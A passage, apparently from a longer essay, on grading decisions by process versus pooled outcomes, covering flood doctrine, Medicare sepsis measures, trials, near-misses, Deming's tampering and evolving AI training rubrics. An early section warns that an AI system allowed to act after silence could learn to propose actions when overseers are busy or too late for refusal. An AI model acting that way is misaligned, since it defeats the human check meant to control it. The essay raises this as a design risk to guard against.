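|---|---|---|
| The model acts at once | 85 | 2 |
| It proposes, and the human answers at once | 79 | 21 |
| It proposes, and the delay loses half the saving | 39 | 8 |

In the simulator, the model does better by acting alone, because the human turns down some good proposals. In real use, proposing an action to the human is better unless the delay destroys more than about 72% of the saving. A trainer who relied on the simulator would give the model authority it shouldn't have.

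The harm caused by delay varies widely. Petrov's departure was in effect a proposal, since other officers could check it and, according to Podvig, nobody would have launched before an explosion. Sullenberger had to act because a consultation would have used up height he couldn't regain. An evacuation order can often wait five minutes for a duty officer, but an intruder might encrypt much of a hospital's network in that time.

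When waiting could do harm, the county or hospital can let the system take small, reversible steps on its own while a human considers the large one. The system could call buses to a depot, or isolate one suspicious machine and leave the rest of the network running. The permitted steps need to be chosen carefully, because even a reversible step can interfere with the human's decision. Switching off a sensor is easy to reverse, but the human would lose evidence needed to judge the proposal.

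Someone must also decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. If the system may go ahead after ten minutes of silence, training could teach it to ask when the duty officer is busy, or to ask so late that nobody has time to refuse. The trainer should therefore score how early the system raised its concern.

Wrong proposals should be penalized too. At the rates above, the model would make 135 proposals in 1,000 dangerous events, and 95 of them would be wrong. A duty officer who sees that record may start refusing every proposal.

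## Using pooled outcomes to correct the doctrine

A good departure from the manual protects one town on one night. To protect the next town, someone has to change the manual. Results can help with that revision, even though graders should ignore them when judging a single decision.

The solution is to grade officials and the manual separately. The county grades each official on process, using the file as it stood when the official decided, and ignores the outcome. Every few years, the state grades the manual on results pooled over all the counties that use it, so no single outcome determines its grade.

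For every event, including the quiet ones, the state needs to know how dangerous the situation looked beforehand, what the official did and why, and what happened. For comparison, it also needs some cases in which officials departed from the manual.

If the state finds that the manual was wrong, officials who reasonably followed it should keep their grades. Lowering those grades would bring back grading by results and give officials a reason to slant the records the state relies on in their own favor.

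### When results become the better judge

Suppose the state wants to know how good the manual's choices are, measured in points. The process grade for one case has a random error of 1 point, because graders differ, and a shared bias of 1 point, because all the graders work from the same mistaken manual. A single outcome has a random error of 5 points, because of luck, but no bias. (These numbers are invented.) After averaging n independent cases, the typical errors are

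process: √(1² + 1² ÷ n)

outcomes: √(5² ÷ n)

| Cases | Typical error of the average process grade | Typical error of the average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| 24 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Averaging removes the random errors but not the bias, so the process grade's error never falls below 1 point. Beyond 24 cases, pooled outcomes are a better measure of the manual, though the process grade is still far better for grading one official on one night.

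The break-even number of cases is 24 divided by the square of the bias. It falls to 6 if the bias is 2 points and rises to 96 if the bias is half a point. If the manual is right, there is no bias, and process grades remain better no matter how many cases the state collects.

At the break-even point, results are still a poor basis for revising the manual. After 24 cases, the average outcome has a typical error of about 1 point, which is as large as the bias being measured. If the state knows what score a sound manual would get, detecting the bias at 5% significance and 80% power takes 7.85 × 25 ÷ 1², or about 196 cases.

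These figures assume that the cases are comparable. Suppose the rivers in this state are more dangerous than those used to set the expected score, and nobody adjusts for the difference. If the added danger shifts every outcome by half a point, the break-even number rises from 24 to 32. At 0.9 points it rises to about 126, and at 1 point or more, outcomes never become the better measure.

The cases must also be independent. Thirty towns flooded by the same storm share its rainfall, forecasts and blocked highways. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, they carry about as much information as 4.4 independent cases (30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2)).

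When disasters are rare, pooled outcomes need more cases to be useful. If a fault in the manual raises the disaster rate from 2% to 4%, the bias is 2 percentage points, while the random error of a single yes-or-no result is nearly 20 points. The random error is now about ten times the bias instead of five, so the break-even number rises to about 95 cases, assuming the random error of a process grade still equals the bias. Detecting the fault takes about 480 cases, even if the state already knows that a sound manual would give 2%.

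The state can collect cases faster by including more places or earlier years, but the places may differ and the old cases may no longer be relevant. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, faced this choice in 2026 with its measures of deaths after heart attacks, pneumonia and three other conditions or operations. According to the fact sheet *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, will add patients in private Medicare plans to make the measures more reliable, and use two years of data instead of three to make them more recent. If the change doubles the number of patients per year, the new two-year period will include a third more patients than the old three-year one. Many hospitals objected that patients in private plans are different. HFMA (2026), an association of hospital finance managers, reports that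 CMS found no statistical difference between the average death rates of the two groups.

### Trials, near-misses, exercises and planned variation

A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence about a doctrine, because random assignment spreads the hard cases across every group. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues ran such a trial of an elaborate protocol for septic shock, with 263 patients at one hospital in Detroit. Staff following the protocol used a catheter near the heart to guide fluids, drugs and transfusions for six hours. Of the patients treated this way, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% under standard care, and the protocol spread into guidelines. The ProCESS trial (2014) tested it again on 1,341 patients at 31 American hospitals. By 60 days, 21.0% of those treated under the protocol had died, compared with 18.2% under a simpler protocol and 18.9% when doctors used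 their own judgement. These results showed no sign that the protocol still helped. Ordinary care had improved since 2001, perhaps partly because of the earlier trial, so the protocol may have helped at first.

A county can randomise parts of its doctrine that come up often, such as how it words phone alerts during minor floods, even though it will never have 1,341 serious floods to assign at random.

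Near-misses are more common than disasters, and reports of them can expose a fault in the rules before anyone dies. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend, but controllers expected them to stay clear of the terrain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. Regulators later clarified what the clearance meant, and in 1976 NASA began running a national system for confidential reports.

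People choose whether to send such reports, so an agency can't use them to calculate how often a problem occurs. The reports also depend on someone recognising the danger. For an event that happens once a generation, there may be few near-misses to report, and the people who remember the last event may have retired.

An exercise doesn't need a real event. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through an imaginary storm, "Hurricane Pam", that flooded New Orleans and left many residents stranded. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before officials had finished turning the lessons into plans. The exercise had revealed a real weakness, but its designers had imagined water flowing over the levees, not walls breaking. An exercise can show that a plan needs more buses than the county owns, but not how often levees fail, because the designers decide that in advance.

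When experts disagree about which of two approved actions is better, an agency can use both and compare the results. In the early 1980s, Minneapolis police agreed to let chance decide whether officers responding to a minor domestic assault arrested the suspect, sent him away for some hours, or gave advice. Lawrence Sherman and Richard Berk analysed 314 cases in 1984. Police records showed repeat violence within six months in 10% of arrest cases, 19% of advice cases and 24% of cases where officers sent the suspect away. Many police forces adopted arrest as policy. Repeat experiments in other cities then gave mixed results, and in some, arrest seemed to increase later violence. A doctrine based on one city's results may be wrong elsewhere, even when the experiment was well designed.

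Planned variation is easiest to justify close to the action threshold, where neither choice is much worse than the other. But small differences take many cases to detect, so learning which choice is better there is slow. The hospital needs variation more than the county does, because once it disconnects its network, it can't see what the intruder would have done.

No single source of data is enough to test the whole doctrine for an event that happens once a generation, but the county can test parts of it more often by studying seepage every wet spring and traffic on holiday weekends. It can then put the results into an expected-value calculation, which will still depend on some guesses, such as how the levee behaves at a water level nobody has seen.

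### Medicare's new sepsis measures

Sepsis is common enough that hospitals' results can be pooled every year. Studies of SEP-1, the all-or-nothing checklist for sepsis care, haven't established whether following it saves lives. In April 2026, CMS proposed a measure of how often sepsis patients return to hospital and asked for comments on a possible measure of how often they die.

The readmission measure covers Medicare patients aged 65 or over who leave hospital after being treated mainly for sepsis. It counts those who go back to an acute hospital for any reason within 30 days (Anishchenko and Murphy, 2026, *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis*). Hospitals with too many readmissions lose part of their Medicare payments. CMS wanted these penalties to start in fiscal year 2029.

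CMS adopted the measure in its final rule of 31 July 2026 but delayed the penalties until fiscal year 2030. Hospitals will first get two years of confidential reports that estimate the effect on their payments. According to the Illinois hospital association's summary, *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (IHA, 2026), the first penalties will depend on patients treated between July 2026 and June 2028. Fiscal year 2030 begins in October 2029, so a hospital that improved its care in July 2026 would wait more than three years to see any effect on its payments.

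CMS did not adopt the mortality measure, which compares a hospital's results with those expected for similar patients:

mortality ratio = patients who died in hospital or left for hospice care ÷ number predicted from age, illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results

A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more deaths and hospice discharges than predicted. For a small hospital, that could easily be luck. If a model predicts 50 of these outcomes, chance alone will usually produce between about 36 and 64, or a ratio from 0.72 to 1.28. Some commenters asked CMS to require a larger minimum number of cases.

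HFMA reports that 81% of an advisory committee supported the ratio for a program that pays hospitals to report data, but only 57% supported it for one that pays them according to performance. Other commenters worried about poor care before patients reached the hospital, the lack of a standard definition of sepsis, and the effect on hospice care. The ratio counts a discharge to hospice against the hospital, but apparently not a death a week after the patient goes home. CMS said it would consider the comments but didn't answer them. SEP-1 remains on the list of reporting measures through fiscal year 2031.

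For now, CMS has adopted the sepsis outcome measure that misses deaths in hospital. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die and 16 of the 80 survivors are readmitted within 30 days, a readmission rate of 20%. If better care saves five very frail patients, three of whom are also readmitted, deaths fall from 20 to 15 but the readmission rate rises to 19 ÷ 85, or 22%. Risk adjustment may correct for some of this, but only if the model accounts for how frail the extra survivors are.

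Many readmissions also have little to do with the hospital. In *SHM Submits Comments on Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment Systems* (2026), the Society of Hospital Medicine cites a study of ten American academic medical centres in which reviewers considered just over 36% of readmissions within a week preventable, and 23% of later ones. The society wants to count only readmissions within seven days. It also supports replacing SEP-1 with a mortality measure, provided CMS shows that hospitals can't improve their scores by changing how they code patients. If a hospital starts labelling milder infections as sepsis, its sepsis death rate will fall without any change in care.

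The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) wants CMS to phase out SEP-1. It argues that evidence about treatment changes faster than the measure does, and that staff must follow 74 steps to extract the data from a patient's record. It considers the mortality ratio much more likely to improve care, but asks for at least a year of pilot testing first.

Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patient organisation, wants to keep SEP-1 alongside the new measures. It points out that care in the first hours affects whether a patient survives, and that SEP-1 is the only national measure of whether that care is prompt. This is a good argument for recording when patients get antibiotics, but a weaker one for paying hospitals to complete every step, because some steps have much weaker evidence than others.

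A similar dispute over blood clots suggests another reason to keep process data. In the same final rule, CMS replaced two measures of whether hospitals gave preventive treatment with one measure of how many surgical patients developed clots. The same advisory committee had voted 65% to 35% against the new measure. Many commenters wanted to keep the older measures as well, because those measures could help hospitals find out why clots occurred. Outcome data also have gaps. AHA warns that a hospital whose records are linked to other hospitals' records will find more clots than one with isolated records, and so may look worse.

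I think CMS should keep collecting some process data but stop paying for all-or-nothing compliance. Without this data, it will know that more patients die at one hospital than at another, but not what the hospitals did differently. Auditors could check a random sample of records for the few steps with the best evidence, which would take much less work than SEP-1 does now. Comparisons of treatments across hospitals would still be confounded, as they were in the SEP-1 studies, so promising differences would need to be tested in a trial before they became doctrine.

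### Rubrics that change during training

Some AI trainers also revise their doctrine during training, because a fixed rubric can miss faults that appear only after a model has learned to satisfy it. The long levee answer, for example, scored higher even though its advice was worse.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy. During training, an AI model compares an answer from the current model with one from a reference model and turns the important differences into new criteria. In the levee case, it might find that the current model's answers put the recommendation after lists of shelters, and add a criterion for stating the recommendation first. The researchers report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several tests.

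Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used evolving rubrics to train *DR Tulu*, a model that searches for sources and writes long research answers. An AI model writes new criteria by comparing several attempts at the same question and drawing on search results. The trainers keep the criteria that best separate the attempts, since the model can't learn from a criterion that every attempt meets.

Both methods can add criteria that the original authors missed, but neither checks the new criteria against what happened after someone followed the advice. Rezaei and colleagues tested their finished models partly on science questions with known answers, which shows whether training helped on those questions but doesn't correct the rubric. The searches in *DR Tulu* bring in outside facts, such as a recent population count, but an AI model still decides how those facts affect the grade.

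The correction comes mostly from another judge's opinion, and adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they share. If every judge learned from the same outdated manuals, a hundred of them could agree on a new criterion that repeats the old mistake. Comparing attempts doesn't help if every attempt recommends staying, because no difference between them would suggest evacuating.

A trainer could test each proposed change to the rubric on simulated floods, using levee failure rates from real records. The trainer would score a fixed set of answers under the old and new rubrics, then check which rubric gives higher marks to advice with a lower expected loss. The simulated floods must stay out of training, and the trainer should replace them from time to time, because a rubric revised repeatedly against the same floods will start to fit their peculiarities. Someone must also compare the simulator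 with real levees, or the test will rely on a programmer's opinion instead of a judge's.

### Deming's warning

Changing a doctrine after every result can make it worse. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called this tampering, and in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) he illustrated it with marbles dropped through a funnel aimed at a target. Each marble rolls a little way off in a random direction. If the person dropping them moves the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last miss, the marbles end up further from the target on average than if the funnel had been left alone.

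Suppose a manual tells officials when to start an evacuation so that the last bus leaves two hours before the water reaches the road. The timing is right on average, but traffic and weather cause random misses with a standard deviation of 3 hours. One night an accident delays the last bus by 3 hours, so the county moves the starting time 3 hours earlier. On the next night there is no accident, and the bus leaves 3 hours sooner than it needed to. If the county corrects for the whole miss every time, each night's error combines its own bad luck with the previous night's:

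new standard deviation = √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 hours

The corrections have doubled the variance, which makes the timing about 40% less precise. If the county instead averages 36 evacuations before changing the manual, luck contributes an error of only 3 hours ÷ √36, or half an hour. The county can then detect a real two-hour mistake in the manual and correct it once.

The same thing could happen to an AI rubric if a trainer revises it after every small batch of answers. A criterion might appear because of a chance difference between two answers and disappear in the next batch. Changing the standard also makes rewards hard to compare, since 0.7 this week may not mean what it meant last week. The trainer should keep one fixed test throughout.

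Deming distinguished the ordinary variation in a process from variation with a special cause, and thought it was a mistake to treat either one as the other. A county that dismisses every flood as bad luck, for example, won't fix its manual even when the manual is at fault.

### When to review the manual

The county should therefore decide in advance what will trigger a review. It could schedule one after 200 comparable events or five years, whichever comes first. If only 12 events occur in five years, reviewers can still check the assumptions and near-misses, but they shouldn't claim the results show the manual is right.

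Between those dates, an unusually high number of disasters can trigger an early review. Suppose a region has 100 dangerous events a year and expects 2 disasters. If it reviews the manual whenever there are 6 or more disasters in a year, a sound manual will cause a false alarm about once in 60 years. But if the true rate has doubled to 4%, the chance of triggering a review is about one in five each year, so the region will wait nearly five years on average. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

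Repeatedly testing the accumulating results for a significant difference also produces too many false alarms. With ten equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The reviewers can use a stricter level for each test, or run the formal test only at the scheduled review.

Some events call for an immediate review however few cases there are:

- A fact in the manual changes. If hundreds of families move in behind the levee, the county can recalculate the 15% threshold that afternoon, without waiting for a flood.
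- One event contradicts an assumption. If a levee fails at a water level the manual calls safe, or fire spreads up the outside of a building that was supposed to contain it, the county should warn its officials at once and check similar sites.
- Independent graders accept several departures for the same reason. Three officials who each found that the designated evacuation road floods early have probably found a fault in the manual.
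- A trial or another region's results show that a different method works better in similar conditions.

The county can review a doubtful rule immediately without rewriting it right away. It can suspend the rule, tell officials what to do in the meantime, and set a deadline for the review. People who didn't write the manual should lead the review. They should record what they changed, what evidence persuaded them, and what result would make them change it back.
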